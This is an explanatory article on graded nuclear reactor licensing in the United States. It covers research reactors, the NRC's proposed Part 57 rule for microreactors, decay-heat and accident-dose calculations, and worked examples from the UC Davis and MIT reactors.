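# Graded nuclear licensing, from research reactors to microreactors

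## What a reactor licence requires, and why small reactors can do less harm

A nuclear reactor is a machine that sustains a controlled chain reaction. Neutrons split the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms, and each split, or fission, releases heat and more neutrons. Reactors vary enormously in power. Idaho State University has one licensed for five watts, about the power of an LED bulb, while the reactor in a large power station produces some 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat. Regulators match the depth of the safety analysis and the strictness of the rules to the hazard of each facility, which they call a graded approach.

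The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates reactors in the United States, has long applied lighter rules to research reactors. These reactors are used for teaching, experiments and isotope production, and do not sell power. In May 2026 the NRC proposed a rule, known as Part 57, that would extend much of this lighter treatment to commercial microreactors, very small power reactors that companies hope to build in factories. AI policy now faces a similar problem, as lawmakers and companies sort models into tiers by the amount of computing used to train them or by what the models can do.

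### The applicant's burden

A reactor licence is legal permission to build or run a reactor under stated conditions, including a maximum power. The American system dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress used the Act to end the government's monopoly on technical data and to make a private nuclear industry a national goal, according to the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*. The Act made the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, responsible for both encouraging the industry and writing the rules to protect the public from it.

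The burden of proof lies with the applicant. A company or university that wants a licence describes its design and site, works out what could go wrong, and shows that the public would be safe if it did. NRC staff then check the case, and they can refuse a licence because the evidence is incomplete, without having to prove that the reactor is dangerous.

Traditionally the applicant makes its case twice, before construction and again before operation. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), trade unions challenged a provisional construction permit for a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit but stressed that it allowed the company only to build the reactor, not to operate it. Before operation, the company's final hazards report had to provide "reasonable assurance" of public safety, and the Commission had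 to make a positive finding that the running plant would adequately protect the public.

### Adequate protection

The adequate protection standard comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and sets the minimum level of safety for every reactor the NRC licenses. The federal appeals court in Washington gave the fullest interpretation of it in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had challenged an NRC rule on backfits, the safety changes the agency orders at plants it has already licensed. The group argued that the NRC could never consider cost when ordering a backfit. The court disagreed and found two tiers of protection in the Act. In the first, the NRC must decide which precautions adequate protection requires and impose them on every licensee, regardless of cost. In the second, it may require additional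 safety measures and decide how strictly to weigh their costs against their benefits. The court still struck down the rule because it allowed the NRC to consider cost in the first tier.

Adequate protection "is not absolute protection", the court added. Congress did not define it with a number, so much depends on the judgement of the people who apply it. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) has reprinted a list of principles that William Ostendorff, an NRC commissioner, drew from the Act and the case law. Under these principles, the agency has wide discretion and may decide case by case, only radiological hazards count, and the standard does not mean "zero risk".

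Under the two-tier reading, the NRC can accept a shorter demonstration of adequate protection for a small reactor where less can go wrong, but it cannot excuse the reactor from that standard because its owner is a college with a modest budget. Congress has separately told the NRC to keep the regulation of research reactors to a minimum.

No reactor is small enough to avoid licensing. In *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), its proposal for Part 57, the NRC considered exempting some small reactors from licensing but decided against it. The Act covers any device that uses nuclear material in quantities that matter for national security, or in a way that can affect public health. The NRC concluded that every reactor meets both tests. On security, US Energy Department rules require operators to account for as little as one gram of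 uranium-235 or plutonium, and any reactor under the new rule would need far more than that. On health, a badly controlled chain reaction can raise radiation, temperature and pressure very quickly, even in a reactor that normally runs at a few watts.

### The classes of reactor

The NRC usually licenses research reactors by thermal power, the total heat they produce. A power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so a reactor with 3,000 MW of thermal power delivers about 1,000 MW to the grid. Power figures here are thermal unless otherwise stated.

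Critical assemblies are at the bottom of the scale. They are arrangements of fuel in which physicists sustain a chain reaction at almost no power to measure how neutrons behave. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, has one with a limit of 100 watts. University reactors come next, with limits of 250 kilowatts (kW) at Reed College, 6 MW at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 10 MW at the University of Missouri. The more powerful or riskier research reactors belong to a legal class called testing facilities, and the American example is the 20 MW reactor of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* gives 0.10 watt as the lowest power for research and test reactors, although the smallest machines on the NRC's list of September 2022 have a limit of five watts. Of the 31 reactors on that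 list, 26 had limits of 1.25 MW or less. The limits of all 31 added up to about 54 MW, under 2 per cent of the power of one large power reactor. *Research Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts the combined power of the world's 250 or so research reactors at little more than that of a single large unit.

Power reactors are built to sell energy. Microreactors would produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts, so the larger ones overlap in power with NIST's reactor, and the legal difference between them is their purpose. Small modular reactors are more powerful, producing up to about 300 MW of electricity per unit, or roughly 900 MW of heat. Today's large power reactors are the most powerful.

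### Three things every design must do

Whatever its size, a reactor needs some means of controlling the chain reaction, removing heat, and keeping radioactive material inside.

Control means holding the number of neutrons steady and being able to cut it fast. Operators do this with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In many research reactors, physical effects also help. In the TRIGA, a common university type, the hydrogen that slows the neutrons down is part of the fuel. When the fuel heats up, so does the hydrogen, which then slows neutrons less well, and power drops before an operator acts.

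A coolant removes the core's heat, and in most American research reactors that coolant is plain water. In pool-type reactors, the core sits at the bottom of an open pool under about 20 feet of water, which also shields against radiation.

Retention depends on a series of barriers: the solid fuel, the sealed metal cladding around it, the tank or pool, and the building with its ventilation system. A failure of either of the other two functions, control and cooling, can breach these barriers and cause a release, because fuel that gets hot enough will burst its cladding and then melt. This happened at Fukushima in 2011, where the chain reactions stopped as they should have, but the cooling then failed and the cores melted. In an explainer for general readers, the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) notes that risk assessments, which count both how likely an accident is and how much harm it would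 do, usually rank the loss of cooling after shutdown as the highest-risk way for radiation to reach the public.

### Why hazard grows with power

A reactor can release no more radioactive material than it contains, and the amount of short-lived material it contains can be calculated from its power. Fission produces fragments called fission products, most of them radioactive. For one of these products, let F be the number of fissions per second, y the share of fissions that produce it, and λ the fraction of its atoms that decay each second. The number of its atoms, N, gains yF a second and loses λN, so it stops growing when N = yF/λ. From then on, the product's radioactivity, λN, equals yF. Since F is proportional to power (one megawatt takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ fissions a second), so is the radioactivity.

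Iodine-131 is one of the most important substances in a reactor accident because it escapes easily from hot fuel and collects in the human thyroid. Its half-life is eight days, so after forty days of steady running it has reached 97 per cent of its maximum level. A 3,000 MW reactor then holds 3,000 times as much of it as a 1 MW reactor that has run equally long. The difference is often larger in practice, because many university reactors run for only a few hours at a time and never come near that maximum.

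The second link between power and hazard is decay heat. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but they do nothing to the fission products already in the fuel, which go on decaying and giving off heat. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) gives the initial rate as 6 to 7 per cent of reactor power, or 180 to 210 MW for a 3,000 MW reactor. It falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Engineers often estimate it with this formula:

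P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the length of the run, both in seconds. The formula adds up the fading heat from every fission during the run. The second term corrects for the run's finite length. A shorter run builds up less radioactive material, so the second term is closer to the first and the decay heat is lower.

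One hour after a year-long run, t is 3,600 seconds and T is about 31.5 million seconds. The terms in the bracket are 0.194 and 0.032, so the decay heat is 0.0101 of full power, or about 1 per cent. It falls to 0.44 per cent after a day and 0.24 per cent after a week. After a run of only eight hours, it would be under 0.04 per cent one day later.

Handbooks credit the formula to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, though Argonne National Laboratory, in *Thermal Decay Heat*, could not find it in the papers usually cited. Argonne expects such estimates to be too high, by up to a factor of two. That error matters little when comparing classes that differ by factors of ten and a thousand.

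| Class | Thermal power | Heat one hour after a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Critical assembly | about 100 W | 1 W |
| University reactor | 5 W to 10 MW, mostly near 1 MW or below | up to 100 kW |
| Testing facility | 20 MW | 200 kW |
| Microreactor | a few kW to several tens of MW | tens of watts to several hundred kW |
| Small modular reactor | up to about 900 MW | up to 9 MW |
| Large power reactor | about 3,000 MW | 30 MW |

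Suppose that a reactor sits in 50 tonnes of water and every pump has stopped. An hour after shutdown, a 1 MW reactor gives off 10 kW of decay heat, as much as five electric room heaters, and warms the water by less than a fifth of a degree Celsius per hour. Bringing the pool to the boil would take more than two weeks even if the heat stayed at that level, and in fact it keeps falling. This is why the NRC can say that research reactors need little or no cooling for short periods after shutdown. A 10 MW reactor gives off 100 kW, and the same pool would take about 40 hours to boil. Its operators have time, but they must be sure that the water stays in the pool and can circulate past the fuel, above all in the first minutes, when the heat is several times greater. A 3,000 MW reactor gives off 30 MW, enough to boil away 48 tonnes of water every hour. It needs a dependable flow of water and somewhere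 to send the heat for days, even if outside power is lost. Much of the equipment in a large plant, and much of its licence application, is there to ensure this cooling.

### Dose, the measure of harm

Regulators use dose, rather than watts or numbers of atoms, to measure how radiation would affect a person at the site fence. Dose is based on the radiation energy that the body absorbs, adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. The American unit is the rem. Most other countries use the sievert, and one rem is 0.01 sievert, or 10 millisieverts.

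An average American receives about 0.62 rem a year, half of it from natural sources such as radon gas, according to the NRC's *Doses in Our Daily Lives*. The same page lists 0.01 rem for a chest X-ray and 1 rem for a full-body CT scan. These figures are approximate, and the Merck Manuals' *Average Annual Radiation Exposure in the United States* lists a single chest view at a fifth of the NRC's figure. It also lists an hour of air travel at between 0.0001 and 0.0014 rem. A dose of around 100 rem within a few hours is enough to make a person ill.

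Agencies describe the risk of small doses differently. The NRC says that 0.62 rem a year "has not been shown to cause humans any harm". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes in *Calculate Your Radiation Dose* that any exposure probably carries some cancer risk, although nobody can trace a particular cancer to a very low dose. Both statements can be true. If the EPA is right, doses below a limit still carry some risk, which regulators have decided to accept.

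### Why power alone is an imperfect measure

Dose does not depend on power alone, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body whose safety standards many countries adopt, advises regulators against setting tiers only by megawatts. Its 2023 guide for research reactors, *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements*, lists power as the first of eleven factors to consider.

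How much of the inventory can escape depends on the form of the fuel. Some microreactor designs use TRISO fuel, in which ceramic layers seal each tiny grain and withstand temperatures that would ruin ordinary cladding. Others dissolve the fuel in molten salt without cladding, so the salt and the vessel have to retain the radioactive material. Pressure can also drive material out. Water leaks from a cracked pool, but high-pressure water flashes into steam as it escapes and carries radioactive material with it. The IAEA counts high-pressure experimental equipment among the features that can put a research reactor in its highest hazard category.

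Burnup, the energy already drawn from the fuel, determines how much of the long-lived fission products a core holds. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so it keeps building up for as long as the core runs. A 10 MW microreactor that ran for twenty years on one load of fuel would hold about sixteen times as much caesium-137 as a 10 MW reactor after its first year, though both would have the same licensed power and the same amount of iodine-131.

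Excess reactivity also makes licensed power a less reliable measure of potential harm. Excess reactivity is the amount by which a core's reactivity would exceed the level needed for a steady chain reaction if every control rod were withdrawn. If it is large, a mistake can send the core to many times its licensed power in a fraction of a second. Licensed power describes normal operation and does not limit such a surge. The limit depends on the reactor's design, which determines how much reactivity one error can add, how fast it can add it, and how strongly the fuel reduces reactivity as it warms.

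The harm from a release also depends on how far the reactor is from people, because a plume thins out as it travels. Small reactors are often closer to people than large ones. Many university reactors stand on busy campuses, and developers want to put microreactors beside the factories and communities that would use their heat and power.

These factors affect how far experience with research reactors applies to microreactors. The NRC expects the microreactors covered by its proposed rule to share many design features with research reactors. But it also expects designs cooled by sodium, lead, helium or molten salt, some using fast neutrons, whereas the research reactors it has licensed mostly use water to slow their neutrons. The IAEA wrote its guide mainly for reactors of up to several tens of megawatts that use slowed neutrons, and warns that fast reactors may need additional guidance. Even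 for the reactors its guide mainly covers, the IAEA gives no formula for combining the eleven factors and leaves the weighing to expert judgement, which the operator must document and submit for review.

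## How regulators calculate the worst accident a small reactor could have

Fuel form, pressure, burnup and distance from people all affect how much harm a reactor could do. US regulators combine most of these factors in one number, the dose a person just outside the site would receive in an assumed severe accident. The applicant calculates this dose, and a low enough result can qualify the reactor for lighter rules. In the proposed Part 57, the limit is 1 rem. The NRC uses this figure to judge how good the design and its safety equipment need to be, and cautions that it is not a dose the agency expects people to receive or would find acceptable.

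### From the core to a person's lungs

The calculation follows radioactive material outwards from the core. It starts with the inventory, which is the activity of each radioactive substance in the core when the accident begins, measured in becquerels (Bq), or decays per second. Analysts usually assume the reactor has run at full power long enough for short-lived fission products to reach their maximum.

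Only part of the inventory escapes from the fuel. Xenon and krypton escape most easily because they are gases. Iodine and caesium also escape if the fuel is very hot, while metals such as cerium mostly stay in the fuel. The source term is the amount, form and timing of the escaping material. In the NRC's proposal, "source term" refers to what leaves the fuel, and "fission product release" refers to the smaller quantity that reaches the open air.

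After radioactive material escapes the fuel, water dissolves some of the iodine, particles settle on floors and walls, filters catch more, and the rest leaks slowly from a tight building. Analysts assign each step a fraction for how much material gets through, then multiply the fractions.

Outside, the wind dilutes the material. The usual model is a Gaussian plume, in which the concentration follows a bell curve both sideways and vertically. For a release at ground level, the concentration along the plume's centre line is:

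χ/Q = 1 / (π × u × σy × σz)

Here χ is the concentration in becquerels per cubic metre, Q the release rate in becquerels per second, u the wind speed, and σy and σz the sideways and vertical spread of the plume in metres. With a wind of 1 metre per second and spreads of 25 and 13 metres, χ/Q is about 0.001 seconds per cubic metre. A plume often reaches that size within a few hundred metres. In still, stable air it stays narrow for longer, so χ/Q at a given distance is higher.

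The last step is the person, whom the analyst places at the worst spot outside the fence. The dose from breathing in the plume is:

Dose = Σ [A × f × (χ/Q) × B × D]

The sum runs over every radioactive substance, or nuclide. A is the inventory of the nuclide, f is the fraction that gets past all the barriers, B is the person's breathing rate, and D is the dose coefficient, which converts each becquerel inhaled into sieverts. D includes the dose the body receives in later years from material that stays inside it.

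### A worked example with iodine-131

About 2.9 per cent of fissions lead to iodine-131, so after some weeks of steady running a core holds about 9 × 10¹⁴ Bq of it per megawatt. The MIT Nuclear Reactor Laboratory's *Safety Analysis Report for the MIT Research Reactor (MITR-III)* gives nearly the same figure. It lists 150,000 curies at 6 MW, or 9.25 × 10¹⁴ Bq per megawatt (one curie is 3.7 × 10¹⁰ Bq).

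Take 10⁻³ s/m³ for χ/Q and 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ m³/s for the breathing rate, about 20 litres a minute. The dose coefficient is 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ Sv/Bq, from an EPA reference for adults. If a 1 MW reactor lost all its iodine-131, the dose would be:

9 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁻³ × 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ = 2.8 Sv, or 280 rem

Dividing 1 rem by this dose gives the share of the iodine that may escape.

| Thermal power | Iodine-131 in the core | Dose if all of it escaped | Share that may escape for 1 rem |
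|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 9 × 10¹⁴ Bq | 280 rem | 4 in 1,000 |
| 10 MW | 9 × 10¹⁵ Bq | 2,800 rem | 4 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 MW | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ Bq | 840,000 rem | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The permitted release is the same in every row, about 3.2 × 10¹² Bq. A 3.5 kW reactor holds no more iodine-131 than that, so it could release its entire inventory and the dose would stay within 1 rem. The owner of a 3,000 MW reactor has to show that fuel, pumps, valves and containment would together hold back all but a millionth of its iodine-131 during an accident. That requires far more evidence than supporting a claim to hold back 99.6 per cent.

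The example covers only one of dozens of nuclides, and only the dose from breathing it in. Gamma rays also reach people from the plume, from material that has settled on the ground and from whatever is still inside the building, and people may later eat contaminated food. The single dose figure counts thyroid dose at only 3 per cent, so 1 rem from inhaled iodine-131 means about 33 rem to the thyroid. At 30 metres from the reactor, χ/Q could be several times higher than the value used here, and the permitted share would be proportionally smaller. In other respects the example is too pessimistic, because it ignores the decay of short-lived nuclides while the building holds them and the loss of particles that fall out of the plume on the way.

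### One fuel element failing in air

Research reactor owners usually base the calculation on a maximum hypothetical accident, a deliberately severe event whose probability they don't have to estimate. For a TRIGA reactor, this is normally the failure of one fuel element in air. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* (2022) for the 1 MW TRIGA of the University of California, Davis, describes the steps in this calculation.

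The university assumed that the cladding splits open on the fuel element that produces the most power, 17.69 kW, immediately after the reactor has run continuously at full power for a year. A year at 1 MW would produce 8,760 megawatt-hours, but the university does not expect the reactor to produce more than 2,000 in any year. It left out isotopes with half-lives under a minute and raised the inventories of all the others by 25 per cent to compensate. On these assumptions, the element would contain 611 curies of iodine-131, about 4 per cent of the total activity of the iodine, bromine, krypton and xenon on the university's list.

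Almost none of this leaves TRIGA fuel. Using a formula from the manufacturer, General Atomics, the university calculated that a fraction of 2.36 × 10⁻⁵, or one part in 42,000, escapes from fuel at 400 °C. That reduces the 611 curies to 0.014. The university then assumed that everything released from the fuel went straight outdoors, with no barrier or filter to hold any of it back, in a light wind of 1 metre per second. It also assumed that the release occurred about 6 metres above the ground, although the stack is 18 metres high.

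The university calculated a dose of 0.56 millirem (mrem, thousandths of a rem) at the fence, 33 metres away, and 0.18 mrem at the nearest home. NRC staff ran the same computer program with slightly different heights and got results about a third higher. Their maximum was 0.92 mrem, at a spot inside the fence, compared with an annual limit of 100 mrem for members of the public. The simple formula above gives 0.17 mrem for the 0.014 curies of iodine-131. This is within a factor of four of the university's figure at the fence, even though the formula ignores every other isotope and assumes the person is much farther away.

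Workers would receive more, 300 mrem if they took five minutes to leave the reactor room and 120 mrem if they left in two. The university also analysed what it considers a more realistic accident, in which an element breaks under water a day after shutdown. The five-minute dose then falls to 21 mrem, because many of the isotopes have decayed and the water holds back much of the iodine.

### Melted plates at MIT

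The 6 MW reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses flat metal fuel plates and is on a city site where members of the public can stand 21 metres away. Its maximum hypothetical accident begins during refuelling, when a foreign object falls into the core tank. The pumps sweep the object into the bottom of the fuel element with the hottest plate, where it blocks five cooling channels. The two outer plates next to the blocked channels still have water on one side, but the four plates between them have none and melt completely.

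The MIT Nuclear Reactor Laboratory assumed that 90 per cent of the iodine in those four plates escapes from the molten metal, that 3 per cent of this gets out of the cooling water, and that 30 per cent of that stays airborne in the building. Together, these fractions put 0.8 per cent of the iodine into the building's air. The building may leak at most 2 per cent of its volume a day at the assumed pressure, or 0.17 per cent in two hours, so about 14 parts per million of the iodine would leak out in that time. A larger share of the gases would leak out, because neither the water nor settling removes any of them.

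At 21 metres, the whole-body dose over two hours was 247 mrem. The highest dose, at 16 metres, was 300 mrem, about half of what an average American receives in a year from all sources. Leaked material contributed only 12 of the 247 mrem. The other 95 per cent, which the inhalation formula leaves out, came from gamma rays from material still inside the building. These rays passed through the building's shell or scattered back down from its steel roof and the air above.

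A later analysis, *Estimate of radiation release from MIT reactor with un-finned LEU core*, repeated the calculation for the low-enriched fuel that MIT plans to switch to. It assumed that five plates melt and found doses of 302 mrem at 8 metres and 393 mrem at 21 metres. Both are below the analysis's goal of 500 mrem, which was based on NRC guidance for non-power reactors.

The Davis and MIT doses depend on different barriers. At Davis, the fuel itself retains almost all the radioactive material, and the public dose would be the same if the ventilation system failed. In the MIT accident, the fuel melts and the dose depends on how well the building contains the release, so MIT has to test the building for leaks periodically. The accident analysis thus determines which equipment an owner has to maintain and test to a high standard.

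MIT's result also depends on people moving away. It counts only two hours of exposure because the laboratory assumed that emergency measures to protect the public would be under way by then. The proposed Part 57 counts the dose over the whole accident to a person who takes no protective action, so MIT's 300 mrem does not show that its reactor would meet the 1 rem limit.

### The credible accident as an alternative

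Part 57 would let applicants use a maximum credible accident instead, the worst accident judged believable for the particular design. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), an NRC staff briefing to the agency's advisory committee, compares the two methods. The hypothetical accident is a severe release that the laws of physics allow, "regardless of probability", and it need not follow any realistic sequence of events. The credible accident leaves out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or excessively cautious, and includes only what could happen given the plant's technology, safety systems and operation. Both methods keep the other pessimistic assumptions, including maximum leak rates, unfavourable weather and an unprotected person in the middle of the plume.

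An applicant who chooses the hypothetical accident has less analysis to do, but the assumed release is larger, so the fence has to be farther from the reactor and more of the equipment has to meet the strictest standards. Choosing the credible accident may justify a smaller release, but the applicant has to show how reliably each system works, often with probabilistic methods.

The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could therefore end up with different site boundaries and different lists of safety equipment. Suppose one applicant assumes the worst about its reactor's vessel and filters, while another tests them thoroughly and proves that the release would be ten times smaller. Dose is proportional to the release, so the second applicant can set its site boundary where χ/Q is ten times higher. If the plume's concentration falls with roughly the square of the distance, the boundary can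 move in from 300 metres to about 95.

The NRC considers both outcomes safe because the calculated dose at the fence is below 1 rem in each case. This approach reasonably rewards applicants for learning more about their reactors. But the reactors are the same, and the same accident at both would give the neighbour at 95 metres about ten times the dose of the neighbour at 300 metres. The nearer neighbour's protection depends on the quality of the second applicant's evidence.

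Good evidence is scarce for designs that nobody has yet operated commercially, but some may come from government projects. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the NRC had completed a rule allowing applicants to use analyses and test data from the US energy and defence departments' demonstration programmes.

In practice the two methods overlap, as they did in MIT's analysis. In 1983 an analyst assumed that 10 per cent of the fission products would escape from the cooling water, and in 1998 another assumed 30 per cent. Both took their figures from power reactor accidents in which the cooling system breaks. The MIT Nuclear Reactor Laboratory pointed out that a blocked channel leaves the cooling system intact. It calculated that only about 0.3 per cent of the water in the core tank would evaporate in two hours, and assumed to be safe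 that 3 per cent of the fission products would escape. The laboratory had good reasons, but it cut this important fraction to a tenth of the 1998 value by asking what was credible in an accident it still called hypothetical.

### Whether the assumed accident is the worst one

The main advantage of using a hypothetical accident is that the applicant and the regulator do not have to agree on how likely it is. There may be few or no reactors of a given type, so estimates of how often a valve sticks or an operator makes a mistake rest on little data and are easy to dispute. The two sides can assume that the failure has happened and debate its consequences, which they can mostly determine from physics and experiments.

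The method works only if no real accident could be worse than the assumed one, so it still depends on judgements about likelihood. The Davis analysis assumes that one fuel element fails, rather than all of them, because the university believes that nothing could damage many at once.

The Davis figures show how much depends on that belief. The whole core produces 57 times as much power as its hottest element. If all the elements split in the same way, the NRC's maximum of 0.92 mrem would rise to about 52 mrem, still within the annual limit for the public. But if a single element overheated and released its iodine and gases as freely as MIT's melted plates, the dose would be more than 30 rem, some 40,000 times the dose from one split element and far above the public limit.

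The university supported its assumption with separate analyses of other accidents. If a drain valve let the water out of the tank, the core would begin to emerge after about an hour. By then the hottest element would be giving off 210 watts of decay heat. In experiments in the 1960s, General Atomics simulated this accident with an element giving off 267 watts and cooled only by air. The fuel reached 600 °C, well below the safety limit of 930 °C. The university also gave up pulsing, which means deliberately letting power surge for an instant, when it applied to renew its licence. NRC staff checked the drain calculation themselves. They also recalculated the escaping fraction and got nearly the same answer, but they used the same General Atomics formula, so this checked only the arithmetic.

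MIT's limit of four melted plates has less evidence to support it. The laboratory cites accidents at two other research reactors, the Materials Testing Reactor and the Oak Ridge Research Reactor, where plates melted after something blocked the coolant flow. Neighbouring plates were discoloured but did not melt. These accidents in similar fuel are better evidence than a calculation, but there were very few of them.

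Microreactor developers will often have less information to work from. Molten-salt fuel has no separate elements that could fail one at a time, so the analyst has to make new assumptions about how much of the salt could leak and how hot it could be. Designs with a lot of excess reactivity need a convincing argument for ruling out sudden power surges like the one that destroyed SL-1, a small US Army reactor, in 1961. According to Dickson and colleagues, an applicant under Part 57 would first have to look for hazards and work out which accidents the design must withstand, then show that the assumed accident is worse than all the credible ones found in that search.

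Under the draft guidance, reactors at the same site can each have their own boundary if they stand far apart and share no safety equipment. If they share a control room or emergency power supply, one failure could affect them all, so the applicant has to add up the releases from every affected unit. An earthquake could also affect several reactors at once, even if they share no equipment. For such cases, the NRC staff suggest treating the combined release as if it came from a single point near the centre of the plant.

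The NRC notes that even a large power reactor could meet a dose limit if its owner bought enough land, and that many of the older rules it would drop for microreactors were meant to deal with unlikely events worse than the analysed release. Part 57 would therefore cap the mass of fuel in each reactor as well as limiting the calculated dose. The cap would limit both the decay heat and the material that could escape if the analysis missed something.

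## The lighter regime for research reactors in US law

The NRC licenses reactors under section 103 or section 104 of the Atomic Energy Act, according to the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015). Section 103 covers commercial and industrial facilities. Section 104(c) covers research and development facilities, and almost every university reactor has a licence under it.

### Section 104(c)

In section 104(c), printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress told the Commission to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as it needs to protect national security and public health and safety, and to allow "widespread and diverse research and development". Congress gave no such instruction in section 103.

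The instruction affects only safety measures beyond adequate protection. When the NRC considers such measures for a research reactor, it must start by presuming that less regulation is better.

The Act's wording shows that Congress kept regulation of research reactors light so that many organisations would experiment. In 1954 nobody knew which reactor designs would work well. Congress treated early power stations as a kind of research too. At first, the Commission could grant a commercial licence under section 103 only after finding that the type of reactor had practical value, and companies built reactors under section 104(b) to demonstrate that value. Congress dropped this requirement in 1970, and new commercial reactors have generally come under section 103 since then.

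### The line between research reactors and testing facilities

The Act requires an expert committee's review and a formal hearing for test reactors as well as power reactors. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission defined which reactors these were. It counted a research reactor as a testing facility if the owner applied to run it above 10 MW, or above 1 MW with any of these features:

- a loop circulating through the core for experiments on fuel
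- liquid fuel
- an experimental space in the core with a cross-section of more than 16 square inches, or a square about 10 centimetres across

The Commission used power as a proxy for hazard and added the design features to account for reactors whose power was a poor guide to their hazard. It did not document its technical reasons, but some are easy to guess. Fuel under test can fail inside its loop, liquid fuel has no cladding, and inserting or removing a large experiment can sharply change the core's reactivity.

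The only organisation to comment on the draft pointed out that the definition of the more strictly regulated class seemed to include pulsing reactors, which normally run at low power but can surge to a megawatt or more for a fraction of a second. The Commission replied that it did not intend to include them and left the wording unchanged. Pulsing reactors therefore stayed in the lighter class, despite the hazard of sudden surges.

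The same wording was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) 55 years later. The NRC replaced it through *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), a rule published in December 2024 that took effect in January 2025. NIST, which owns the country's only operating testing facility, had asked the agency to drop the "arbitrary" 10 MW threshold and use accident analysis instead. The NRC agreed, conceding that neither megawatt figure had a documented technical basis and that power level doesn't reflect safety features or the barriers that must fail before radioactive material can escape.

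Under *Definitions* in the current Code of Federal Regulations, a non-power reactor is a testing facility if its calculated accident dose is above 1 rem. The Commission can also classify a reactor as a testing facility because of the risk from its design, operation or use.

The new test measures hazard more directly but is harder to apply. An application states the reactor's power, but the dose depends on which accident, release fractions and site boundary the applicant chooses for its analysis. An applicant close to the dose limit may not know which procedure it faces until NRC staff have accepted that analysis. The Commission can reclassify a reactor, which offers some protection against an optimistic calculation, but the definition sets no criteria for doing so.

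Other parts of the rules still depend on a reactor's power. The NRC inspects reactors of 2 MW or more every year and smaller ones every two years. It also kept the old definition of a research reactor for the annual fee exemption, because Congress had written that definition into law.

### Why the accident criterion is 1 rem

Until 1994 the NRC generally accepted calculated accident doses of up to 0.5 rem to the whole body for research reactors. It then cut the annual dose limit for the public to 0.1 rem and began comparing accident results with that figure. This meant judging a severe and improbable accident against a limit designed for normal operation. The agency's appeal board had already objected to this practice in 1972, in a case about Columbia University's reactor, when the limit was still 0.5 rem.

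The NRC took the 1 rem criterion from the EPA's guides for radiation emergencies. The guides recommend that people shelter or evacuate when they would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem, and recommend no action below 1 rem. An accident that meets the criterion should therefore not require anyone outside the fence to shelter or evacuate.

The draft rule counted only the dose from escaping radioactive material. The final version also counts direct and scattered radiation from inside the building, which was the main source of dose in MIT's analysis.

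### What changes when a reactor crosses the line

A reactor with a calculated dose above 1 rem can still be licensed, but it falls into a class with a looser dose criterion (25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid) and stricter procedures. The owner must apply the siting rules written for power reactors, and the NRC must prepare a full environmental impact statement before it permits construction.

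The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, must also review the application and publish a report. The Commission must hold a hearing on the construction permit even if nobody objects. The NRC regulation *Hearings and report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* applies the same two requirements to commercial reactors, including those that produce medical isotopes but no power.

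| | Research reactor | Commercial non-power reactor | Testing facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident dose criterion | 1 rem | 1 rem | 25 rem whole body, 300 rem thyroid |
| Licence term | no end date | up to 40 years | up to 40 years |
| Advisory committee review | not required | required | required |
| Hearing on construction permit if nobody objects | not required | required | required |

The table shows that licensing requirements depend on a reactor's purpose as well as its hazard. A university reactor and a company's isotope reactor could have the same design and the same calculated dose, but only the company would face the committee review, the hearing and a licence that expires.

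The hearing may become less of a burden. In April 2026 the NRC published *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, a rule that loosens the requirements for conducting mandatory hearings. It removes only requirements that the Act does not impose, according to *NRC Modernizes Reactor Licensing Hearings*. The Act itself requires the hearing for testing facilities, so only Congress could end it. A House subcommittee has approved a bill to make uncontested hearings optional, the American Nuclear Society reported in *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*.

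### NUREG-1537, the review guide

For decades research reactor owners had little guidance on what to put in an application. In 1996 the NRC published NUREG-1537, written after the Commission ordered staff to separate research reactor licensing from power reactor licensing. Part 1 lists what applicants should submit and in what order, and Part 2 describes what NRC staff should check and what counts as acceptable. The guide is not binding, so applicants may propose other methods.

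The safety analysis report for a research reactor covers much the same subjects as one for a power station. It describes the site, the structures, the reactor and its cooling, the safety systems, the instruments and electrical supply, radiation protection and waste, and the organisation that will run the plant. It also analyses accidents and proposes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the reactor is operated.

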